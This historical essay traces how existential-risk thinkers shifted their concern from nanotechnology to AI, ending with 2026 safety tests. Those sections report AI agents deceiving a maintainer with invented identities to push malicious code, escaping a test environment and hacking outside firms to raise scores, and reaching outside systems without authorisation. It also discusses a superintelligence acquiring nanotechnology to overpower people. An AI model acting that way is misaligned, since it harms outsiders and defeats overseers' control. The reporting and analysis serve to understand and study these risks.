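Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity if people face it without a superintelligence, and let *a* be the chance that superintelligence does so. If superintelligence comes first, and a friendly one would remove the danger from nanotechnology, the chance of surviving both is 1 − *a*. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*), which is smaller unless *n* is zero or *a* is one. For example, with *n* at 50% and *a* at 20%, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving if superintelligence comes first and a 40% chance if nanotechnology does.

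This argument does not show which technology is more dangerous. In the example, working on superintelligence is better even though nanotechnology is much deadlier. Bostrom could therefore put the misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his list of sudden disasters in 2002 and recommend superintelligence as a remedy in the same paper. Someone who accepted his argument would have a reason to move their time and money to AI even if they remained just as afraid of nanotechnology.

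The argument assumes that *a* is the same in either order, but it might not be. Nanotechnology could make superintelligence more dangerous by supplying huge amounts of computing power before anyone knew how to use it safely. Yudkowsky had asked for that much computing power in March 2000. He reckoned that 10^21 operations a second might let him reach AI by brute force, and that with 10^24 he could evolve one from a population of programs, which would require even less understanding of the result. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), Drexler estimated conservatively that atomically precise manufacturing would cut the power needed for a given computation by a factor of about a million. The possibility that nanotechnology would make superintelligence more dangerous strengthens Bostrom's case for wanting superintelligence first.

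The argument is weaker when it is used to justify haste. Bostrom concluded that people could minimise the overall risk by creating superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but care and speed conflict. Suppose that hurrying is the only way to get superintelligence first, and that it makes superintelligence more dangerous. With the same figures as before, hurrying is worthwhile only if it raises *a* from 20% to less than 60%. If *n* is only 10%, that limit falls to 28%. The preference for superintelligence first therefore holds for almost any estimates, but the case for rushing requires a very high estimate of the danger from nanotechnology.

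Bostrom was more confident than Yudkowsky had become about the outcome if the designers got the goals right. He argued that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would keep it, because changing the goal would make it less likely to be achieved. But he also described a well-meaning team that makes a mistake and creates a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. So in his view, the initial design determined whether AI would remove the danger from nanotechnology or end everything. Anyone who had come to the subject because of nanotechnology therefore had an obvious reason to study that design.

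### How accidental grey goo lost its place

Meanwhile, nanotechnology specialists were arguing that the best-known danger of their field, runaway replicators, was the least important. Drexler and his co-authors had said in 1991 that engineers had no reason to build a replicator that could live in the wild. Later writers added arguments about physics and factory design.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*, Robert Freitas (2000) supposed that someone had released machines able to eat living things, and asked how fast they could consume the biosphere. Taking apart and rebuilding biological material releases heat, so a faster swarm produces heat faster. Freitas assumed that the machines would use about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they processed. A swarm slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 °C, which he took as roughly the least warming that would reveal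 it, would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. A faster swarm would be detectable sooner.

This raised the estimate from Drexler's two days to something closer to two years, but it did not make grey goo harmless. Freitas's reassurance depends on people detecting the heat and having a defence ready, and he recommended continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface and research on countermeasures. Anyone who agreed with Yudkowsky that active shields were a pipe dream would have learned only that the destruction would be slower.

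In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that the dangerous machines were unnecessary because fixed factories could do all the copying that manufacturing required. They concluded that governments could prohibit anything resembling a free-living replicator without hindering manufacturing, and that military competition was the greater problem.

The paper's distinction between a fixed machine and a free-living one is sound, even though its authors wanted people to stop associating molecular manufacturing with grey goo. Drexler had described the factory design in 1992, before grey goo became a political liability in Washington. But a prohibition works only if people obey it, and the paper left open the possibility that someone could deliberately build a replicator, though this would be very difficult and bring little benefit.

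Phoenix and Mike Treder took the same position in *Nanotechnology as Global Catastrophic Risk*, their chapter in a 2008 volume that Bostrom co-edited. They worried more about war and the deliberate use of nano-built weapons than about a runaway accident.

None of these arguments relied on a failure to build anything. Freitas used thermodynamics, and Phoenix and Drexler assumed the factories would work. The arguments also didn't reduce the overall danger attributed to nanotechnology, because they shifted the concern from accidents to weapons. Consistent with this, the Oxford participants rated weapons far more dangerous than accidents in 2008.

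The downgrading may have had a larger effect on people who knew the subject only by its most famous scenario. Someone who equated nanotechnology risk with grey goo, and then heard Drexler himself dismiss accidental grey goo, could easily conclude that nanotechnology was no longer a worry. A cheap-weapons race is also a less distinctive fear, because it resembles other arms races, and it takes much longer to explain than a swarm of machines consuming the planet.

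### What Open Philanthropy found to do

In June 2015 Open Philanthropy asked whether a donor should fund work on these risks. It called its review a shallow investigation and based it mainly on conversations with five specialists. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the review, had worked with Drexler at the Future of Humanity Institute, so he was not hostile to the idea.

Beckstead reported Drexler's view that grey goo could only come about by deliberate design. Beckstead himself was highly uncertain whether it was possible at all, how much atomically precise manufacturing would help someone make it, and whether anyone would want to. The specialists expected advance warning unless a government worked in secret, and they disagreed about how plausible a secret government project was. Beckstead concluded that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk.

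Beckstead found little for a donor to do in the meantime. Policy research might have limited effect until experts agreed on whether the technology was feasible and when it might come, and a significant effort of that kind would be premature, according to the review's notes. A donor could fund research to settle whether the technology was feasible, but that research could also bring it closer, and Beckstead did not know whether that would be good or bad. Richard Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. For comparison, the Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135 in 2013, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, another small non-profit, had $2,194.

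Drexler told Open Philanthropy in January 2015 that, unlike AI, atomically precise manufacturing had no technical research agenda for its safe development. He did not think researchers had neglected to create one, because he believed that factory machinery posed no risk of large unintended physical consequences and that the danger lay mostly in what people chose to make with it. He thought the best safeguard would be factories that could make only a narrow range of products, and that ensuring everyone built that kind was mainly a problem for institutions.

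Which danger is the main one matters a lot to a donor. Researchers can study how to keep a machine from pursuing the wrong goal before the machine exists, but to keep governments from misusing a factory, they must persuade those governments to negotiate over one that most chemists think will never work. Drexler himself found it hard to imagine such ideas gaining political traction unless more people accepted that the technology was feasible.

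One of the AI agendas that Beckstead mentioned came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky had proposed the organisation fifteen years earlier to build AI before nanotechnology arrived. By 2015 it had the kind of research agenda that the study of nanotechnology risk lacked.

Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, took part in the January conversation. He heard the case for taking nanotechnology seriously from its originator, but the notes record only Drexler's points, not what Amodei thought of them.

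### Nanotechnology as something an AI would build

When these people stopped treating nanotechnology as a separate danger, many of them came to regard it as something a superintelligence would invent. In 2003 Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop mature molecular manufacturing, along with weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. This was partly why he thought the first superintelligence might have no rivals.

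Yudkowsky gave a fuller version in 2008, in his chapter of the volume that also included Phoenix and Treder's. He argued that an AI that thought much faster than people would still act slowly if it had to wait for human hands and factories. It would therefore seek what he called rapid infrastructure, tools that work at close to its own speed. Molecular nanotechnology would suit this purpose because its basic operations are fast and because atoms are identical, ready-made parts from which the machinery could copy itself. In his example, the AI acquires nanotechnology within a week, after which it would not need robot armies or blackmail.

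In this argument, AI has a physical means of carrying out its plans, which den Otter's "God vs monkeys" had left unspecified. The argument also changes how people count risks, because deaths from replicators designed by a hostile AI are deaths from AI in any survey that asks about causes. A worrier could therefore have shifted to AI some of the probability they would have assigned to nanotechnology in 1999, without changing their mind about what molecular machines can do.

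The argument also gives a reason to take nanotechnology seriously despite its slow progress. If human chemists are unlikely to build an assembler this century, nanotechnology by itself is a distant danger. But if a superintelligence could build one in a week, assemblers would arrive shortly after superintelligence, however little progress chemists had made.

The weak point of the argument is its timescale of a week. Moriarty's team lost most of a year to practical trouble with diamond. More intelligence would have helped them choose better experiments, and might have led them to silicon sooner, but somebody or something would still have had to run the experiments and wait for the results. Nobody knows how far a superintelligence could replace such work with calculation. Yudkowsky would reply that the AI needs only one fast route to physical power and that nanotechnology is an example. This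 is reasonable, and it means that a proof that assemblers are impossible, which would have ended the original worry about nanotechnology, would only weaken the worry about AI.

### What the passing years added

Yudkowsky turned against his own plan in 2002, Bostrom published his argument about order in 2003, and Phoenix and Drexler separated factories from replicators in 2004. The dates make it fairly clear that these three steps were not responses to missing progress. By 2004, no deadline that the worriers took seriously had passed, except perhaps Yudkowsky's earliest possible date for a war.

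Open Philanthropy, by contrast, reached its 2015 conclusion because it found no focused research effort, no agreement about feasibility and no sign that the technology was close. If a laboratory had demonstrated a small working factory in 2012, Open Philanthropy could have accepted everything Drexler said about grey goo and still made arms control for nanotechnology an urgent cause.

The lack of progress in nanotechnology also changed what Bostrom's argument implied. His formula covers only the case where nanotechnology comes before superintelligence. Let *p* be the chance of that, *n* the risk from nanotechnology if it comes first, and *a* the risk from AI if people take their time over superintelligence. Their chance of surviving both technologies is then (1 − *pn*)(1 − *a*). With *n* at 50%, *a* at 20% and nanotechnology certain to come first, hurrying was worthwhile even if it raised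 the risk from AI to nearly 60%. If *p* falls to 10%, hurrying stops being worthwhile once it raises that risk to 24%. As assemblers failed to appear, most of the reason to hurry disappeared, but there was still reason to make superintelligence safe.

The arguments alone had not been enough to push nanotechnology down the list. Bostrom's reasoning had been in print for five years when participants at the Oxford conference still ranked nanotechnology weapons level with superintelligence as a cause of extinction. The arguments had given them good reasons to work on AI, and several already did, but had not convinced them that nanotechnology was unlikely to kill everyone.

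## The view that advances in AI decided the matter

If arguments alone did not push nanotechnology down the list of priorities, perhaps it fell because AI began to work and nanotechnology did not. Drexler, who had worked on both, told an audience in 2018 that for years people could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and "now it's the other way around".

This explanation is strong for the years after 2012 but much weaker for the years before, when some of the people worried about these technologies had already decided which to prioritize.

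### From an image contest to the United Nations

In the autumn of 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto, including Geoffrey Hinton, won an annual image recognition contest with a deep neural network, a many-layered program that learns from examples. Given five guesses per picture, the program missed the right label about 15% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up. The researchers had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Google hired Hinton the next year.

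Bostrom's institute at Oxford was already turning towards AI. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009 and that its chapter on AI was growing too large. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference devoted to AI, where Demis Hassabis spoke for a new company called DeepMind. Sandberg dates the institute's turn to AI from that meeting, more than a year and a half before the Toronto result. Drexler joined the institute in the same year, so it had not lost interest in nanotechnology.

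The chapter became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) credits the book with a huge influence on elite opinion about the danger of AI. Its argument owed little to deep learning, but readers in 2014 could see AI improving quickly, unlike readers of Bostrom's paper in 2003.

Funding for AI safety then grew. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large risks, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico with people worried about AI, and made its first safety grants, including $1.8 million to Oxford researchers. Open Philanthropy, which had found little to fund in nanotechnology that year, gave Bostrom's institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. According to Sandberg, private individuals had given the institute a total of £760,000 before 2016. The later grants also paid for work on other subjects,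 but AI safety and the new field of AI governance had become the institute's signature topics.

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model, which is a network that learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. It could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each. OpenAI released ChatGPT, built on GPT-3's successors, to the public in late 2022. In May 2023 Hinton left Google over fears about AI's future and signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Less than two weeks after the statement, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed steps towards global governance of AI. He cited the signatories and said, "We must take those warnings seriously". Britain opened a government institute for AI safety that November.

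The sequence fits the growth in money and official attention well, but it doesn't explain why LessWrong readers were already choosing AI over nanotechnology in 2012. One image-recognition contest is unlikely to have persuaded many of them.

### Progress that paid for itself

Almost all the value of Drexler's factories would have come once they worked, whereas AI researchers could sell partial successes and even dead ends. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied narrow rules to narrow problems, did not lead to general intelligence. But one that configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, according to a history quoted in Muehlhauser (2016).

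An investor can expect a higher return from a technology that pays at each step than from one that pays the same total only at the end. Suppose a technology needs ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success if the previous ones succeeded. If it pays ten units only after the last step, the chance of any payment is about 11% and the expected return is 1.1 units. If each step pays one unit when it succeeds, the expected return is about 3.6 units, although the chance of finishing is the same. If each step has only a 50% chance, paying at each step gives about a hundred times the expected return of paying only at the end. Early earnings can also fund the next step, which makes someone more likely to attempt it.

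Another advantage for AI companies was that they could make their models more capable by using more computing power. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that a language model's prediction error fell smoothly as they used more computation to train it. With a suitably large model and enough data, the error was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computation. Ten times the computation therefore cut the error by about 11%. This gain was small but predictable, so a company could estimate it before paying for the computation. Companies couldn't tell from a lower error which new abilities a model would have, and some of those abilities surprised them.

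Nobody working on mechanosynthesis had anything like this. With ten times the budget, Moriarty's team could have bought more microscopes, but each microscope's tip would still have been hard to repair on diamond.

The contrast is less sharp for Drexler's preferred route through proteins, since designed proteins can be useful as medicines long before anyone builds a factory out of them. But a company selling medicines has no particular reason to go on to develop stiff machinery, whereas a company selling a language model has an obvious reason to make a more capable one.

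Steady progress in AI also gave people something to check their beliefs against. Someone who doubted in 2012 that a computer could hold a conversation could check again every year. There was almost no new evidence until 2026 on whether a mechanical tool could place carbon atoms where an operator wanted them. In his 2018 talk, Drexler urged people to reason from existing AI systems rather than from an idealised rational agent. He expected progress to come piecemeal, with AI taking over a growing share of AI research. This is a slower and more ordinary process than Good's machine redesigning itself, though Drexler thought it could still end in superintelligence.

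### What the machines could do by 2026, and what they did

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests the most advanced models, often before their release. In 2026 it reported that the length of the tasks they could complete on their own, in a narrow set of cybersecurity tests, had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster. It also found that both the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve and the apparent speed of progress depended partly on how much computation evaluators allowed during a test. Models that anyone can download performed about as well on the cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Joy had worried in 2000 about technologies that people could misuse with knowledge alone, and a downloadable model that can break into computers comes close to that.

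The original fear was that a capable machine would pursue its goal in ways its makers did not want. UK AISI saw a small example of this in its own tests in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

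The conditions were unusual. The institute had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The task was very hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions implied that no legitimate solution existed. Although nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, nobody had told them to deceive anyone either, and some misbehaved even with the correct instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, too many to attribute to a single anomalous run.

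In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and a longer technical report examined the obvious excuse for the attack, that the model took everything for a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the moment before the attack with simulated tools. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it still attacked in every run when they let it continue the task. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack prevented the attack in 22 of 25 runs.

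That is fairly strong evidence against the excuse, at least for this model. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they had said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did much better. Järviniemi and colleagues thought this might be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that the situation could be an alignment test. It is therefore unclear how the model would act when it saw no sign of a test.

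Other companies' tests produced incidents too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on an evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models, wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access, gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but most of those transcripts probably gave the models no opportunity to do this, so the search does not give a useful estimate of how often models do it when they can.

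These incidents are evidence about whether AI behaves dangerously, which people in 2002 could only argue about. None of them was a catastrophe, and none involved a superintelligence. There is no comparable evidence about assemblers, for or against, because no assemblers exist.

### How far the worry spread

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its incident, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models. Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, who had taken part in Open Philanthropy's 2015 conversation with Drexler.

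According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the letter's signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter did not ask for an immediate halt, and someone could sign it while thinking disaster unlikely. Even so, it is hard to imagine a thousand chemists in 2003 asking the US government for a way to slow molecular manufacturing.

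Cynics attribute such warnings to self-interest. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen argued that some AI chief executives would make more money if regulation protected them from new competitors. That motive is plausible for an executive but less convincing for a large number of employees, although many of them own shares and might benefit too.

The worry also spread well beyond the companies. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five US surveys based on random samples, and in every one more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, whereas in 2021 the ratio was about two to one. In a separate Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 38% were "very" concerned and 35% "somewhat" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

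It is easy to read too much into the 73% total, because the question raised extinction with people who might not have brought it up themselves, and "somewhat concerned" can cover a passing unease. Many people who dislike AI are thinking of other things, such as their jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) covers a poll in which 64% of Americans held that view, but they need not have had superintelligence in mind. American opinion is also unusual. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries.

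So the worry reached the public, at least in the United States, though it was mixed with several others. Most of these people have probably never read Bostrom or heard of the extropians. They were reacting to products they could use and news they could read, as one would expect if advances in AI decided the matter.

### The argument that superintelligence does not follow

AI could become very capable without the takeover that Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They objected to treating AI as a separate species with its own plans to save or destroy people.

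The dissenters held to their view as the models improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect its effects to come only as fast as people and organisations change. They reject what they call technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will overcome every practical obstacle and transform society by itself. They want many kinds of defence besides making models behave as intended, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected.

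Their objection resembles the doubt that a superintelligence could invent nanotechnology in a week, except that the delays come from changing laws and retraining staff as well as from running experiments. How much this slows an AI depends on how far it needs people's cooperation. The July incident gives some support to both sides. The agent deceived people on the live internet without needing any organisation to adopt it first, but an ordinary human review stopped it, which is the kind of resilience these critics want more of.

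More evidence of what AI can do may never settle whether it will transform society. Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about this mostly disagree about how technologies develop over long periods, and that technical expertise can't decide the matter. They are right that benchmark scores don't show whether progress will continue or what a society will do with it. But they perhaps go too far in treating the disagreement as philosophical, since anyone who expected machines to stall at simple tasks made a prediction that turned out to be false.

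Advances in AI thus gave people worried about AI much better evidence for the first half of their argument, that machines would become very capable, and some evidence that such machines could misbehave. These advances have not yet shown that one machine could overpower everyone else.

### If deep learning had stalled

If the Toronto network had proved as narrow as earlier expert systems, useful for little more than sorting photographs, concern about AI might have faded as concern about nanotechnology did.

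An earlier decline in discussion of human-level AI is a rough precedent. Good guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. In 1972 a survey of 67 computer scientists found that 59% expected machines with adult human intelligence within fifty years. Progress then disappointed nearly everyone. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and he knew of no further survey of their forecasts until 2005. The commercial boom of the early 1980s was mostly about selling narrow programs, so it did not revive the idea.

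But the extropians took up the danger of AI in the 1990s, when most experts had stopped discussing such dangers. Muehlhauser noticed that a tight-knit group of futurists from that decade made a good share of all recorded AI forecasts. Lack of progress in AI had not deterred them, because they reasoned from brains, computer hardware and the logic of self-improvement. Another stall would not have weakened those arguments, and computers would have kept getting cheaper.

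But their own forecasts would have begun to damage their credibility. Yudkowsky had expected AI by 2020, and Bostrom had predicted in 1997 that computers would become powerful enough for human-level AI between 2004 and 2024. If those years had passed and AI could do little more than sort photographs, outsiders would have treated these forecasts as they treated Joy's date for assemblers. Donors would have had less reason to pay for safety research, and young researchers less reason to choose it.

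Most likely, the small circle around Bostrom and Yudkowsky would still have put AI first, as many of its members did by 2012, but almost nobody else would have joined them. AI would probably have stayed near nanotechnology on the long lists of emerging risks, with a few researchers and an occasional conference devoted to it. There would have been no extinction statement for Guterres to respond to, and pollsters would have had no reason to ask Americans about the risk.

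## The case that the worriers judged well

Bostrom and Yudkowsky would probably have kept AI at the top of their lists even if deep learning had stalled, and their defenders credit them for that persistence. Defenders say that a few people took seriously a danger that most experts dismissed, stayed with it for years, and picked a technology that governments now worry about too. The same people stopped prioritising nanotechnology when it failed to appear.

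Defenders of the worriers credit them with foresight and responsiveness to evidence. Foresight means ranking AI high before there was much evidence that it would work. Responsiveness means moving to AI after that evidence arrived, and away from nanotechnology when no such evidence arrived for it. A person can have either ability without the other, and someone who ranked AI high early may have done so because they paid little attention to evidence.

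### Working on AI safety before AI worked

The earliest example is Drexler, who recalled in his 2018 talk that he had discussed AI safety with Marvin Minsky around 1990. Minsky told him to write the ideas up, but Drexler had produced a developed version only very recently, a delay he described as "decades of procrastination on something important".

If Drexler's memory is right, he, a central figure in nanotechnology, saw the problem more than twenty years before the Toronto network, and a founder of AI research thought it deserved a paper. But neither man seems to have treated it as urgent. Drexler finished *Nanosystems* instead and kept writing about nanotechnology for another two decades.

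The Singularity Institute, renamed MIRI in 2013, made a much larger commitment. It says it turned to aligning AI with human values between 2000 and 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build a community, through Yudkowsky's essays and an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. By the time of the Toronto result, it had been concerned with alignment for about nine years.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute began its AI research later than its reputation suggests. Bostrom founded it in 2005, and its first major project, which was EU-funded, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg writes that AI was among the risks that most worried its members but was not yet a core part of their academic research. In those years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. It hired Stuart Armstrong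 and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety in 2011 and 2012.

In 2012 Bostrom also published a paper on two ideas that had circulated informally, neither of which depended on deep learning. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different goals would have reason to seek many of the same things, such as resources.

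AI researchers provide the best evidence that all this was unusual. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, convened a panel of prominent researchers to consider AI's long-term effects. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion or any large-scale loss of control, and suggested explaining to the public why such outcomes were unlikely. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck people as alarmist. Five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

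The outsiders were therefore right, if the test is whether AI became far more capable and specialists came to take its dangers seriously. The catastrophe has not happened, and the panel may yet prove right about that. The two groups may also have disagreed less about probability than it seems, since the Oxford participants' 5% estimate for extinction from AI is also low. But the outsiders wanted to start work on the dangers when the panel wanted to reassure people.

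Defenders sometimes exaggerate how alone the outsiders were. More people thought of the problem than built an institution around it. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), two mainstream AI researchers, Weld and Etzioni, asked how to define harm formally, how an agent could avoid causing it without impractical amounts of computation, and how it should resolve conflicts between its goals and the need to avoid harm. They subtitled the paper "a call to arms". In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of ideas about catastrophic risk from AI up to 1993, Muehlhauser also points out that these ideas did not all occur at once to a few people.

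The Foresight Institute, however, had been preparing the world for assemblers since 1986, with at least as much patience, and no assembler has appeared. Early commitment alone therefore can't show good judgement. Recognising a problem also doesn't mean knowing what to do about it. MIRI's leaders gave up on the research programme they had begun in 2017, and MIRI now writes that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

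### The price of entry

Ben Garfinkel, who had worked on AI governance at the Oxford institute, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that Yudkowsky's past forecasts, including the one about nanotechnology, were too poor for his current ones to deserve special weight. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments with probably the best defence of Yudkowsky's record.

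Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident but thought this mattered much less than Garfinkel supposed. Weather forecasters put probabilities on questions that somebody has already chosen, but a new field has far too many possible questions to examine them all, so the rare skill is finding the ideas that deserve attention. Ngo thought that a few people supply most of these ideas, and that others underrate these people because it is hard to imagine failing to think of an argument once it is familiar. In his view, people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made any big claims, and anyone who does make big claims will have a mixed record.

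He also warned against rewarding caution too much. Someone who blends their own view with everyone else's before speaking will look better calibrated than someone who reports where their own reasoning leads. Readers who trust only the cautious speaker end up deferring to people who are deferring to others, and ignoring whoever had the new idea.

Garfinkel answered that an innovative thinker need not have reliable probabilities. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that people making decisions do need them. Suppose a funder is considering moving nearly all its biosecurity money to AI safety. Preventing extinction by pandemic makes a difference in only one future in 10,000 if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, but it could make a difference in more than half of futures if that chance is below 50%.

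Ngo replied with the example of an organisation that is valuable only if Yudkowsky's main claims are right. Yudkowsky thinks those claims are 90% likely to be right, and everyone else thinks they are 10% likely. A funder might halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and then give it 30% of the weight. The result is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%, which is only twice the figure the funder would get by ignoring Yudkowsky. Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely decide whether to make a grant in such an uncertain field. Shah objected that people also disagree about how useful each action would be, and that those estimates can differ by factors of thousands.

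Ngo used nanotechnology as an example. Someone who gives it a 50% chance of arriving within a decade and someone who gives it a 90% chance would probably both recommend working on it or on its safety.

But Yudkowsky's own history is a counterexample. His 1999 advice to rush to superintelligence made sense only because of his overconfident belief that nanotechnology would almost certainly destroy humanity otherwise. With a moderate estimate of that danger, the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion, that it is better to take time over AI.

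Ngo preferred to judge people by how well their past advice would have worked out, and he thought Yudkowsky's main effect was to start technical work on alignment much earlier. Shah agreed that this was probably good on balance, but he knew of machine learning researchers who had dismissed the subject because Yudkowsky put them off, and he suspected that Bostrom and others might have drawn people to it anyway. Yudkowsky's advice after 2002 to work out how to make AI safe before anyone built it does well by Ngo's standard, but the plan on which he founded his institute does badly, as he later recognised.

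### Letting nanotechnology go

Most of the worriers gave nanotechnology less and less space until they no longer listed it separately. A dogmatic group would have kept its prophecy and, when 2010 passed without assemblers, moved the date to 2020 and then to 2035.

They also dropped other research topics and beliefs. According to Sandberg, the Oxford institute had published many papers on human enhancement by 2010, and academic and public interest was still high, but its members moved on because they expected enhancement to matter much less over the coming years than AI and catastrophic risks. In a strategy update after the release of ChatGPT, MIRI listed several reversals. Until 2023, for example, it had put more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement to halt AI. Its chief executive wrote that when an old belief turns out to be wrong, "we should just ditch" it and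 move on.

The estimates for nanotechnology also fell far enough to suggest that people were learning something. If the participants in the 2008 survey had spread their 5% for nanotechnology weapons evenly over the years to 2100, twelve uneventful years would have lowered it only to a little over 4%. To get below 2%, as Ord did in 2020, someone would also have to conclude that the technology was harder or less dangerous than it had looked. That was a reasonable conclusion by then. The comparison is inexact, though, because Ord was one person estimating a slightly different outcome over a different period.

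But hardly anyone announced a change of mind. Drexler explained the shift by the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without losing respectability. If people stopped mentioning nanotechnology because it embarrassed them, they would have gone quiet whatever the evidence showed. Yudkowsky wrote several essays about his early mistakes, but they were mainly about AI, and Garfinkel could not tell when he had given up his forecast for nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy's 2015 review is the clearest exception, because Beckstead investigated the question and published his reasons. Sandberg had evidently not concluded that atomically precise manufacturing was impossible, since even in 2024 he wrote that it might grow in importance faster than many expect, thanks to advances in protein engineering and AI.

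A more serious objection is that AI missed its early deadlines too. The years in which the Singularity Institute had expected its own AI to surpass people went by with neither that AI nor assemblers, yet by 2012 Yudkowsky's readers were far more worried about AI than about nanotechnology. If they had simply been following the evidence from missed deadlines, they would have lowered their estimates for both technologies.

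Defenders can fairly answer that computers had kept getting faster, while nothing similar had happened for assemblers. They can also say the argument for worrying about AI never depended on a date. That is true of Bostrom's argument, but it means no missed deadline could have counted against it. Dropping nanotechnology therefore shows that the worriers could give up one belief, but it is weak evidence of how they would have treated AI if it had kept failing.

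### The technology that could invent the others

A machine that can solve any problem people can, and many they can't, could design better bombs and vaccines, and perhaps assemblers too. AI could therefore bring forward almost any other dangerous invention, whereas most other inventions would do little to bring forward AI. This gives people a reason to put AI first without knowing how AI or nanotechnology will turn out. Anyone could have worked this out from Good's 1965 paper, and it underlies Bostrom's preference for getting superintelligence before nanotechnology. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues also began with Good in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, when they set out the Singularity Institute's aim of preventing a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

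Of the four points in the worriers' favour, this is the hardest to dismiss as hindsight, because they wrote the reasoning down before anyone knew the outcome. However, it shows only that AI would matter enormously, not that it would be dangerous. In 2000 Yudkowsky treated the same power as a reason to build AI sooner. Bostrom knew the argument in 2002 and still put the misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his list of sudden disasters. Ranking AI first as a danger also requires the premise that a very capable machine would probably not share human goals unless its makers took great care. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that such a machine could have almost any goal, supports part of that premise but doesn't establish which goals are likely.

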